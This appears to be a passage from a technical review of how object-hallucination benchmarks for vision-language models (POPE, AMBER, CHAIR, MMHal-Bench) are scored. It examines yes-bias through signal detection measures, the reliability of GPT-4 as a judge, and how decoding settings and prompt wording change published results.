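A model that answers yes for 84% of present objects and 16% of absent ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. Lowering its threshold by half a unit raises those rates to 93% and 31%. Its $d'$ is still 2, but $c$ falls to −0.5 and accuracy drops from 84% to 81%. A positive $c$ would mean the model tends to answer no.

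The yes rate, the share of all questions that a model answers with yes, is easier to report. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures yes bias as the gap between this rate and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

F1 can rise without any sensitivity at all. Suppose a model ignores the image and says yes with probability $q$. On a balanced test, its precision is ½ and its recall is $q$, so

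$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac12\times q}{\frac12+q}=\frac{q}{q+\frac12}.$$

F1 is 50% for a model that answers by coin toss, and it rises with the share of yes answers to 66.7% for a model that always says yes. Accuracy is 50% in both cases.

### InternVL2.5 before and after tuning

Neuhaus and Hein tested two sizes of InternVL2.5 before and after a form of preference tuning called mixed preference optimization (MPO). Their tables for POPE's original labels contain the counts needed for $d'$ and $c$. Averaged over the three versions of POPE, tuning took the 26B model from 1,402 to 1,439 correct yes answers out of 1,500, and from 216.7 to 310.7 false ones. The hit rate rose from 93.5% to 95.9% and the false-alarm rate from 14.4% to 20.7%, so

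$$d'_{\text{before}}=1.51+1.06=2.57,\qquad d'_{\text{after}}=1.74+0.82=2.56.$$

The criterion moved from −0.23 to −0.46. The table shows the same calculation for each version and for the 8B model, with arrows pointing from the values before tuning to those after.

| Model and version | Yes rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, average | 54.0% → 58.3% | 2.57 → 2.56 | −0.23 → −0.46 | 89.5% → 87.6% |
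| 26B, random | 48.7% → 51.5% | 3.26 → 3.21 | 0.12 → −0.14 | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| 26B, popular | 54.4% → 58.6% | 2.54 → 2.54 | −0.24 → −0.47 | 89.1% → 87.3% |
| 26B, adversarial | 58.8% → 64.8% | 2.22 → 2.16 | −0.40 → −0.66 | 84.7% → 81.1% |
| 8B, average | 52.8% → 53.8% | 2.51 → 2.49 | −0.16 → −0.21 | 89.2% → 88.9% |
| 8B, random | 47.6% → 48.0% | 3.26 → 3.28 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 94.4% → 94.6% |
| 8B, popular | 53.3% → 54.7% | 2.47 → 2.42 | −0.18 → −0.24 | 88.8% → 88.0% |
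| 8B, adversarial | 57.6% → 58.7% | 2.15 → 2.13 | −0.34 → −0.38 | 84.5% → 84.0% |

Tuning hardly changed either model's sensitivity, but it made the 26B model more likely to answer yes. Its criterion moved by about a quarter of a unit in every version, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on random questions and 3.6 points on adversarial ones. With a criterion of zero, the tuned 26B model would score about 90% on average, slightly more than the untuned model did.

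The criterion $c$ also differs between versions for the same model. All three versions use the same yes questions, so the hits are the same. The extra yes answers are all about absent objects that are harder to rule out, and these objects shift the midpoint from which $c$ is measured. The change in $c$ therefore does not mean that the model becomes more willing to say yes, and only values of $c$ from the same questions are comparable. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, saw the yes rate climb in the same way on POPE questions about GQA images and took it as a sign of bias. Their finding that the yes rate was already high when the model received no image is better evidence of bias.

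The result for the 26B model depends somewhat on the labels. With RePOPE's corrected labels, its $d'$ rises from 3.41 to 3.66. That increase comes from about nine questions. The model missed 12 of some 1,180 present objects before tuning and fewer than 3 afterwards, and $z(H)$ changes quickly when $H$ is close to 1. The 8B model's $d'$ stays at about 3.1 or 3.2. The larger model may have improved slightly, but its false yes answers increased by about half on the new labels too.

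### What MPO trains on

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced MPO in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, mainly to improve step-by-step reasoning in InternVL2, the previous generation, rather than to reduce hallucination. About 2.5 million of their examples come from questions with a known answer. The model writes several solutions to each question, and those that reach the right answer become preferred responses while the others become rejected ones.

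Another 750,000 or so pairs target hallucination indirectly. The preferred response is the model's own. The rejected response keeps the first half of the preferred one, but the model completes it without the image, so the second half is guesswork. This is close to corrupted-response data, and no person or model compares two responses in either part of the data. The InternVL2.5 results therefore show how preference tuning can change the yes rate, but not how human and AI labellers differ.

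Using the image-free completions as rejected responses does reduce invented objects in captions. Wang and colleagues kept RLAIF-V's prompts and preferred responses but replaced its rejected responses with these completions. After training on the new pairs, the share of InternVL2-8B's Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 18.4% to 7.6%, compared with 7.3% after training on RLAIF-V's own pairs. Nothing in the method obviously explains why the later 26B model became more likely to answer yes.

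### Imitating tuning with a constant

In Lee's *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, by contrast, all four models tuned from LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes less often on POPE than the base model did. RLAIF-V's yes rate fell the most, from 43.9% to 34.6% on adversarial questions, and its accuracy there fell from 85.1% to 81.7%. These figures imply that it said yes to 66% of the objects that were present, down from 79%, and to 2.9% of those that were absent, down from 8.8%. It hallucinated a third as often, but its accuracy fell because it missed more of the objects that were present.

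Lee then tested whether a change in the criterion could account for the results. A model's yes/no answer depends on the difference between its scores for the two words. Much as in the early-stopping test, Lee added a single constant to the base model's score difference to match a tuned model's yes rate, then compared the two models. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.8 points in every version of POPE, and they gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of the questions. Unlike $d'$, this comparison does not require normally distributed evidence, and it leads to the same conclusion that tuning had little effect on these models' ability to answer POPE questions.

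That is surprising for RLAIF-V, because its tuning made invented objects much less likely in captions than real ones. That training evidently did not help it tell present objects from absent ones in yes/no questions.

A shift in the criterion can also raise a score. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding methods, which aim to suppress hallucinations without training by comparing the model's word scores with its scores for a distorted input. When a model always picks its most likely word, these methods push its answers towards yes, which helps mainly when the model was saying no too often. Changes unrelated to hallucination, such as a different prompt, gave comparable POPE results. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether such methods push false yes answers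 further from yes than correct ones. In random pairs of one false and one correct yes answer, the method that adds noise to the image did this 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Two other methods did so 64% and 69% of the time.

A shift towards "no" is just as ambiguous. *VaPR* (2025) reports that preference-tuned models answered "no" more often on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions, and attributes this to better perception and reasoning. A stricter criterion for answering "yes" would produce the same shift. The shift would be evidence of better perception only if false "yes" answers fell by more than a stricter criterion would explain, given the loss of correct "yes" answers.

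### What F1 leaves out

Three models in Neuhaus and Hein's tables have almost the same average F1 on POPE's original labels:

| Model | F1 | Yes rate | False yes answers (of 1,500) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 43.7% | 64 | 2.68 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 88.8% | 49.0% | 153 | 2.44 | 0.05 |
| InternVL2.5-26B after MPO | 88.8% | 58.3% | 311 | 2.56 | −0.46 |

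The last model hallucinates almost five times as often as the first. From F1 alone, a reader could not tell them apart.

If a paper also gives accuracy, the reader can recover the yes rate. On a balanced test with accuracy $A$, F1 equals $H/(H+1-A)$, and therefore

$$H=\frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1},\qquad \text{yes rate}=H+(1-A)-\tfrac12.$$

For the tuned 26B model on adversarial questions, $F_1=83.5\%$ and $A=81.1\%$ imply a yes rate of about 64.5%, close to the actual 64.8%. A quicker check is whether F1 is higher than accuracy, which happens exactly when the yes rate is above 50%. Both methods apply to one version of POPE at a time, since an average of three F1 scores is not the F1 of the pooled answers.

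Many papers report only one score, without a yes rate. Wang and colleagues report that MPO raised InternVL2-8B's POPE score from 86.9 to 87.0 when the model answered directly, and from 82.9 to 88.1 when it reasoned first. Without a yes rate, we can't tell whether the large second gain came from better use of the image, a different criterion for answering yes, or both.

### AMBER's F1 rewards "no"

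On AMBER's yes/no questions, F1 favours models that say no, whereas POPE's F1 favours models that say yes. This is because Wang and colleagues, who built AMBER, calculate precision and recall for questions whose correct answer is no.

Whether F1 counts yes or no as the positive answer can reverse a ranking. The correct answer is no for half of AMBER's questions about attributes, such as colour, number and action. LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 71.0% of these questions and InstructBLIP to 49.5%. AMBER counts no as the positive answer, which gives LLaVA-1.5 an F1 of 64.6% and InstructBLIP 76.3%. Counting yes as positive, as POPE does, would give 76.9% and 76.0% for the same answers. The two models are about equally good at distinguishing questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no ($d'$ is 1.50 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.42 for InstructBLIP), so the 12-point gap in AMBER's F1 comes from the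 criterion, which is how readily each model says yes.

The mix of questions adds to the effect. The answer is no for all 4,924 of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, and the published scores imply that it is no for about 66% of all its yes/no questions. A model that always said no would have an F1 of about 80%, higher than six of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested. They count accuracy over all questions to guard against this, but the same model would still be right about 66% of the time. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a model that assesses building damage. If most cases are severe, a model that flags damage more readily can score better without distinguishing the cases any better.

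### When captions and questions disagree

Yu and colleagues give Object HalBench and AMBER scores for the same models in the main results table of the RLAIF-V paper. RLHF-V, which learned from human corrections, invents objects in far fewer descriptions than LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human choices between responses, but does worse on AMBER's yes/no questions. They do not report yes rates, so the last two columns below are estimates from accuracy, F1 and the 66% share of questions whose correct answer is no, assuming AMBER's standard scoring. A model that answered every question correctly would say yes about 34% of the time.

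| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 | Implied yes rate | Implied $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (base) | 54.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 47% | 1.4 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 72.6% | 75.0% | 57% | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 40% | 1.7 |
| POVID | 48.1% | 82.9% | 87.4% | 31% | 1.8 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5% | 76.8% | 84.5% | 17% | 1.4 |

RLHF-V's low accuracy on AMBER seems to come from its tendency to say yes. It apparently said yes to about 94% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and 38% of those whose correct answer was no, while LLaVA-RLHF said yes to about 80% and 20%. The two models distinguish these kinds of questions about equally well, but AMBER has twice as many no questions as yes questions, so a bias toward yes lowers accuracy. LLaVA-RLHF's reinforcement learning also included 10,000 yes/no questions with a penalty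 for wrong answers, which may have given it a better threshold for saying yes.

The criterion matters even more when comparing human and AI feedback. RLAIF-V 7B beats RLHF-V by 4.2 points in accuracy and 9.5 in F1, but its implied sensitivity is lower than RLHF-V's and no better than its own base model's. Its lead on this test appears to come from answering no more often. RLHF-V is a larger model with a different base, so this comparison doesn't show that human feedback caused its higher sensitivity.

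POVID, which learned from answers with added errors, shows how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. Its AMBER F1 equals GPT-4V's (87.4%), but it invents objects in 48.1% of its descriptions, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. Its implied yes rate should be read with some caution because it is lower than the base model's, whereas Lee found that POVID said yes more often than the base model on POPE. Either POVID's tendency to say yes depends on the questions, or the two evaluations ran the model differently.

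In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues had already objected that yes/no tests do not reflect how models behave in long, open-ended responses, and they tested only free-form answers. POVID's scores support this objection. In a yes/no test, the model judges an object named in the question, but when it writes a caption, it chooses what to mention and builds on its own earlier words. *THRONE* adds that POPE asks about only a few of the classes absent from each image, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations a model can produce. A false-alarm rate of 4% looks low over three questions, but over 75 absent classes it would mean three invented objects per image.

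Yes/no tests are still useful despite this objection because they count missed objects as errors, which CHAIR and Object HalBench do not. Together with the yes rate, they can also show when a model has merely become more cautious. Such caution partly explains both RLAIF-V's low rate of invented objects in captions and its many wrong "no" answers on POPE.

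## How much do MMHal-Bench scores depend on the judge?

CHAIR and POPE compare a model's output with a list of objects, so they can't score an answer about where a photograph was taken or which of two boats is in front. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench for open-ended questions like these and had GPT-4 score the answers. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 32.3% of answers from Silkie, which was trained on GPT-4V's ratings, and in 51.0% of answers from RLHF-V, which was trained on human corrections. When people rated the two models on MHumanEval, which contains the same 96 questions plus 50 image descriptions, the rates were 54.1% and 55.5%.

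### Questions, judge and scale

The 96 questions combine eight question types with 12 subjects, such as animals, food and vehicles. Five types target errors about attributes, comparisons, counts, positions or surroundings. A sixth asks about absent things, such as whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam. The other two ask for full descriptions or test skills such as reading text. Sun and colleagues wrote new questions for images from OpenImages, a photo collection separate from COCO, so that models would not have seen them in training. They chose questions that made the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate, which puts that model at a disadvantage. It averaged 0 out of 6 on the questions about absent things.

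GPT-4's public interface accepted only text at the time, so the judge does not see the image. It receives a list of object categories in the image, the question, an answer written by a person, and the model's answer. It writes a short explanation and then chooses a rating:

| How informative is the answer? | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very, with good analysis or reasoning | 6 | – |
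| Very | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat | 4 | 1 |
| Not | 3 | 0 |

Papers usually report the average rating and the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers rated 2 or lower.

The average MMHal-Bench score combines accuracy and informativeness, so one can improve without the other. In Sun and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's average from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 67% to 68%. For the 13B model, the average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the hallucination rate from 55% to 57%. LLaVA-RLHF's higher scores therefore came from answers that GPT-4 rated as more informative, not from fewer answers with hallucinations.

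A model can also score well by making few claims. In one of the judge's worked examples, a sign in the photograph welcomes visitors to Houston. The model answers that the picture shows an airport but that its location can't be determined, and this answer is labeled free of hallucination. By that standard, a model that replied "I can't tell" to every question should average 3, with a hallucination rate of zero, whereas the best model in the original paper averaged 2.53. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score highly and recommend using a second test that measures helpfulness.

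### How often do people agree with GPT-4?

The judge often has too little information to check an answer. Another worked example concerns a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach. The model's answer calls the dog brown and places it near the water. The example treats "near the water" as a hallucination because the image shows no water, but neither the object list nor the human answer mentions water. They don't mention the dog's colour either, yet the example doesn't count "brown" as a hallucination. GPT-4 has the same problem with every detail that the human answer leaves out, so it can accept an invented detail that sounds plausible or reject a true one.

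Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether answers from LLaVA 13B and IDEFICS 80B contained a hallucination. On the full test, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's, so a judge that labeled every answer a hallucination would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. The questions were meant to make LLaVA give wrong answers, so 84% is a little low. Either GPT-4 missed some errors, or LLaVA answered some questions differently when it was tested.

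Later checks of GPT-4 as a judge were less favourable. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the annotations were incomplete. They kept its informativeness scores but had people decide which answers contained hallucinations.

For the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing answers from six models and treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. Human reviewers agreed with 85 of 100 results. That isn't directly comparable with the 94%, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a hallucination, and 34 of the 100 results were ties. The reviewers also only had to accept or reject GPT-4's result, and they might have agreed less often if they had first made their own choice.

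*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the benchmark as a whole, using GPT-4o to judge 20 versions of nine open models. Scores from two runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.88, as did scores from the original and rephrased questions. The judge's scores correlated at 0.75 with human ratings on a sample of the questions.

Even a high correlation would not show that the hallucination rates are right. If a judge missed a third of every model's faulty answers, its rates would correlate perfectly with the human ones and still be a third too low. Yan and colleagues' models also ranged from weak to fairly strong, which makes them easier to rank than several models tuned from the same base.

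### More text or a look at the image?

A judge that sees the image can check details that the annotations omit, but it is then a vision-language model and may hallucinate too. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues considered GPT-4V for this role and rejected it because it kept misjudging which objects were present and how many there were. That objection has probably weakened as models have improved.

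They instead gave GPT-4 more text about each image. Their benchmark, RefoMB, has 120 images with three instructions each. GPT-4V described every image in response to six prompts, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions into a draft. People then added missing details and corrected errors in at least three rounds. The finished descriptions average 706 words.

GPT-4 uses the description to compare a model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction. It judges which answer has fewer hallucinations and then which is more helpful, so RefoMB can report accuracy separately from helpfulness. Reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 results, compared with 85 for MMHal-Bench, and only 9 were ties. The descriptions may still omit details that GPT-4V overlooked and nobody added.

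Yan and colleagues also kept the judge text-only, but they gave it a simpler task. Their benchmark, HQH, has 4,000 questions about Visual Genome images. The judge first decides whether the main answer matches the reference answer, then counts any further claims that contradict the image. The correlation with human ratings was 0.96. Some of the improvement over MMHal-Bench may come from better questions, since the team removed faulty ones by hand. The simpler task probably helped too, as checking one claim at a time helped RLAIF-V's labeller.

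### Why does Silkie's lead disappear?

Silkie leads RLHF-V by 19 points when GPT-4 judges the responses and by about 1 point when people do. Some of the difference could come from the 50 long descriptions from Object HalBench that are included in MHumanEval, the human-judged benchmark.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Converting the percentages to counts gives 79 responses with hallucinations out of 146 when people judged Silkie, and 31 out of 96 when GPT-4 did. If GPT-4's count was right, 48 of the 50 descriptions must contain hallucinations to make up the difference.

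That would be a surprisingly high number of faulty descriptions for Silkie. The RLHF-V paper reports human ratings for the 96 questions separately, so subtraction gives the number of faulty descriptions for each model it covers. RLHF-V had 31 out of 50, and Qwen-VL-Chat, Silkie's base model, had 39. Silkie should have fewer than Qwen-VL-Chat, because it invents objects in 27.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 40.4% for the base model. GPT-4 therefore probably undercounted the hallucinations in Silkie's 96 answers.

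One possible reason is that GPT-4, the judge, and GPT-4V, the labeller, come from the same company and may rate answers similarly. GPT-4 might therefore favour a model trained on GPT-4V's ratings. As a test, the table compares human verdicts from the RLHF-V paper with GPT-4's verdicts from the RLAIF-V paper. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Source of preferences | Faulty answers according to people (of 96) | According to GPT-4 | Difference |
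|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | People | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | People | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4V | Not public | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | None from GPT-4V's ratings | 50 | 37 | 13 |

GPT-4 was most lenient towards Qwen-VL-Chat, which had not yet been trained on the ratings used to produce Silkie. It was much less lenient towards GPT-4V, where any bias towards a related model should have been strongest. GPT-4V made fewer mistakes for a judge to overlook, but the difference remains after allowing for this. GPT-4's count was lower by 3 out of 30 for GPT-4V and by 13 out of 50 for Qwen-VL-Chat.

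Suppose that GPT-4 also undercounted Silkie's faulty answers by 13. People would then have found 44 faulty answers to the 96 questions, or 46%. That leaves 35 faulty descriptions, which is plausible because it falls between RLHF-V's 31 and Qwen-VL-Chat's 39. Silkie would still have fewer faulty answers than RLHF-V, but by 6 instead of 18. RLHF-V would have 4 fewer faulty descriptions, which reduces Silkie's overall lead to the 2 responses reported in MHumanEval.

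On this estimate, two-thirds of Silkie's lead on MMHal-Bench comes from GPT-4 grading Qwen-VL models more leniently. Kinship would have an additional effect only if people had found errors in fewer than 35 of Silkie's descriptions. That is possible, but if they had found errors in 31, as they did for RLHF-V, kinship would account for only 4 more answers.

GPT-4 could have misjudged individual RLHF-V answers even though the difference is small, because its errors can cancel out. If it misses ten hallucinations and wrongly flags nine good answers, its total is off by only one. It may be especially likely to wrongly flag detailed answers, since they contain more true statements that the human answer doesn't mention. Qwen-VL-Chat may have scored better because its answers contained fewer such details, but the published totals aren't enough to tell.

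RefoMB provides further evidence against a strong kinship effect. GPT-4 is also the judge there, but with a thorough description of each image, it did not rate Silkie as more accurate than RLHF-V. Silkie's win rate for trustworthiness against GPT-4V's answers was 38.9%, compared with 41.4% for RLHF-V and 40.9% for Qwen-VL-Chat. These differences are tiny for a set of 99 instructions. If GPT-4 generally favoured models that learned from GPT-4V, Silkie should have kept a clear lead. It led only when helpfulness also counted, with 21.2% compared with 17.7% for each of the other two.

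These calculations combine results from two papers, which may have used different answers from the same models. The human ratings may not be fully consistent either. The MHumanEval rates for older models are identical in both papers, so Yu and colleagues probably reused them and had Silkie rated later, perhaps by other people. To test kinship directly, researchers could give the same saved answers to people, GPT-4 and a judge from another company. If kinship matters, GPT-4 but not the other company's judge should be more lenient towards Silkie than towards Qwen-VL-Chat.

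Silkie is also only one example of AI feedback. GPT-4 gave both RLAIF-V models the same hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench as Silkie, 32.3%, although their feedback came from open models. On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 44.5% of the smaller model's responses and 35.6% of the larger one's, compared with 54.1% of Silkie's. The three models therefore tie when GPT-4 judges MMHal-Bench's 96 questions but differ by up to 18.5 points on the human-rated test. The descriptions added in MHumanEval may explain much of the difference, since RLAIF-V's training concentrated on removing false claims from responses, many of them long descriptions.

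### One model, several scores

The average ratings also vary between papers. The table compares the main results table in the RLAIF-V paper with figures from elsewhere.

| Model | Main table of the RLAIF-V paper | Other published figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.02 | 2.53 | The original LLaVA-RLHF paper |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.76 | 2.89 | The Silkie paper |
| Silkie | 3.19 | 3.02 | The Silkie paper |
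| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.86 | 2.37 | Average of the eight question types in the RLAIF-V appendix |

Using a different paper's published score can change how methods rank. In the RLAIF-V table, RLHF-V scores 2.45, which is well above LLaVA-RLHF's 2.02 but slightly below the 2.53 that Sun and colleagues reported for LLaVA-RLHF. It can also change how much a method seems to help. Training on GPT-4V's ratings improved Qwen-VL-Chat's score by 0.13 points according to the Silkie paper and by 0.43 according to the RLAIF-V table.

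Some of this variation is chance, since the benchmark has only 96 questions. Different answer-generation settings could also contribute, as could the judge, since OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4. A table that copies scores from earlier papers can mix these versions. For example, the RLAIF-V appendix includes scores for models that did not exist when Sun and colleagues ran their test, but its scores by question type for the original LLaVA match theirs to the last digit.

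Researchers still use MMHal-Bench with its original kind of judge. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies its judge only as GPT-4. The researchers tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and tuned them with a form of DPO that emphasizes the reasoning. After tuning, MM-Eureka's average rating rose from 3.33 to 4.01 and its hallucination rate fell from 54.2% to 40.6%.

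Both changes are improvements, but the comparison with older results is mixed. The tuned model's average score is higher than the 3.49 that GPT-4V received in the RLAIF-V table, but its hallucination rate is also higher, at 40.6% compared with 28.1%. Both can be higher because the scale gives extra credit for analysis, and reasoning models produce a lot of it. The hallucination rate is more relevant to a question about hallucination, although it depends on what the judge can verify just as much as the average score does.

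## How much do prompts and decoding settings matter?

Some of the variation in MMHal-Bench scores between papers may come from how each team ran the model. The effect of these choices is easier to measure on CHAIR and POPE. With a 512-token limit, for example, 46% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mention an object that isn't in the image, compared with 21% with a 64-token limit.

### From probabilities to text

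A decoding method is a rule for choosing each token from the probabilities that the model assigns.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same image and prompt produce the same text each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draws more varied, while at a low temperature sampling is nearly greedy.

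At each step, beam search extends several partial texts and keeps those with the highest total probability. Suppose a caption starts with "Dogs" with probability 0.6 or "Two" with probability 0.4. The likeliest next word has probability 0.5 after "Dogs" and 0.9 after "Two". Greedy decoding starts with "Dogs" and produces a pair of words with probability 0.30. Beam search with two beams finds the pair starting with "Two", which has probability 0.36.

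A token limit cuts the text off after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.

### Token limits and beam search in CHAIR

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues ran CHAIR with two token limits and two decoding methods.

| Decoding | Token limit | Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
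| Greedy | 512 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.2% | 12.9% | 80.3% | 97 |
| Greedy | 512 | LLaVA-RLHF | 43.6% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 118 |
| Greedy | 64 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.0% | 6.2% | 66.3% | 55 |
| Greedy | 64 | LLaVA-RLHF | 19.6% | 5.4% | 64.9% | 54 |
| Beam search | 512 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 13.9% | 79.9% | 96 |
| Beam search | 64 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.2% | 5.8% | 64.0% | 53 |

The 64-token limit cuts most captions roughly in half, so it tests only the early part, where models make fewer errors. It also hides differences in length. With more room, LLaVA-RLHF's captions are about 20 words longer than LLaVA-1.5-7B's, but under the short limit they are equally long, and LLaVA-RLHF's lead in CHAIRi shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.8.

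Beam search raised CHAIRs by 3.2 points at 512 tokens and lowered it by 2.8 points at 64 tokens. In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) also found an increase for long captions, from 48.6% with greedy decoding to 53.4% with beam search, using their own copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Differences of this size can decide whether a method appears to work. OPERA, which modifies beam search to reduce hallucination, had a CHAIRs of 46.8% in Xing and colleagues' long-caption test. That is 2.6 points better than ordinary beam search but 0.6 points worse than greedy decoding. Their own method, which changes how the model encodes the positions of image patches, beat the baseline by 3.2 points with greedy decoding and by 0.8 points with beam search.

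Sampling seems to matter less for captions. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang found a CHAIRs score of 21.6% with greedy decoding and 23.2% with sampling.

The choice of images adds more variation. Many papers, including Xing and colleagues', score captions for 500 random COCO images, and different teams may draw different ones. When the true CHAIRs rate is near 50%, the rate in a sample of 500 typically differs from it by about two points. Published CHAIRs figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a high token limit vary by about that much, such as Lee's 47.2% and Wang and Lai's 50.0%.

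Chance cannot explain every discrepancy, however. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a CHAIRs of 50.0% for its base model in one table and 33.4% in another. The finished method scores 41.4% in the first table and 11.2% in the second, so some setting other than the draw of images probably changed between them. The method lowers CHAIRs by 8.6 points in the first table and 22.2 in the second. Comparing the first table's baseline with the second table's result would give a reduction of 38.8 points.

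### Small changes in wording

Xing and colleagues asked for descriptions "in detail" and warned that asking for them "in brief" would change caption length and therefore the CHAIR scores. Even two requests for short text can have very different effects on LLaVA and other models. Li and colleagues gave five models the prompts "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

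| Model | Words: caption / description | CHAIRs: caption / description | CHAIRi: caption / description |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 36 / 99 | 25.4% / 76.8% | 14.8% / 30.2% |
| LLaVA | 64 / 91 | 32.7% / 62.7% | 10.5% / 18.8% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 12 / 46 | 15.0% / 36.2% | 11.1% / 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25 / 116 | 9.5% / 31.5% | 6.7% / 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 9 / 8 | 3.7% / 3.4% | 2.6% / 2.5% |

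Measured by CHAIRi, LLaVA hallucinates less than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt but more with the second. InstructBLIP writes only eight or nine words with both prompts, so its low rates are weak evidence of how often it would hallucinate in a long description.

Using the same prompt for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because models write different amounts in response. Preference tuning might also change how a model responds to a word like "brief", in which case the prompt would affect the base and tuned models differently.

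### One model, several POPE baselines

On POPE, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters more. Yin, Si and Wang give an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B answers a question about a cell phone, assigning a probability of 91.2% to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always gets this question right, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. Sampling can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, but this happens less often because the model's most probable answer is usually correct.

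The table shows published accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's COCO questions. The visual contrastive decoding (VCD) baseline comes from the paper that introduced VCD. Lyu and colleagues label this baseline direct sampling.

| Source of the result | Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD baseline | Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Yin, Si and Wang | Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
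| Yin, Si and Wang | Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

Greedy decoding adds about 3.5 points in each version but only 0.8 to 1.7 points for Qwen-VL, so no fixed correction can make sampled and greedy scores comparable.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the apparent effect of human feedback. Xing and colleagues copied the VCD baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B into their POPE table, alongside LLaVA-RLHF accuracies of 85.9%, 83.9% and 82.6%. LLaVA-RLHF appears 2.0 to 3.6 points better than that baseline, but it is 1.0 to 1.9 points worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. If LLaVA-RLHF also answered greedily, the second comparison is the fair one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of human feedback, because LLaVA-RLHF has a different base model and, in this table, 13 billion parameters.

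Sampling can also make preference tuning look more effective than it is. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question, and tuning raises this to 90%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90% with sampling, but it is 100% before and after with greedy decoding, because tuning only raised the probability of answers that were already the most likely.

### A parallel case: contrastive decoding

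Contrastive decoding, which compares word scores for real and distorted inputs, had a similar effect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), for example, reports that using a distorted instruction in this comparison improved POPE accuracy by 7.0% for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

These methods include a rule to stop the comparison from promoting implausible words. It removes every token $y$ whose probability is too far below that of the most likely token:

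$$p(y) < \beta \max_w p(w).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold in the cell phone example is 9.1%. The rule removes "yes", whose probability is 8.8%, so sampling always produces "no", as greedy decoding does.

Yin, Si and Wang applied the rule by itself, without any comparison between inputs. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracies on the COCO questions:

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
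| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the rule only | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with full VCD | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy decoding without VCD | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

Instruction contrastive decoding had the same accuracies as the rule alone (85.4%, 84.1% and 81.8%), so its comparison step didn't improve accuracy for this model. This doesn't refute the gains reported for two other models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

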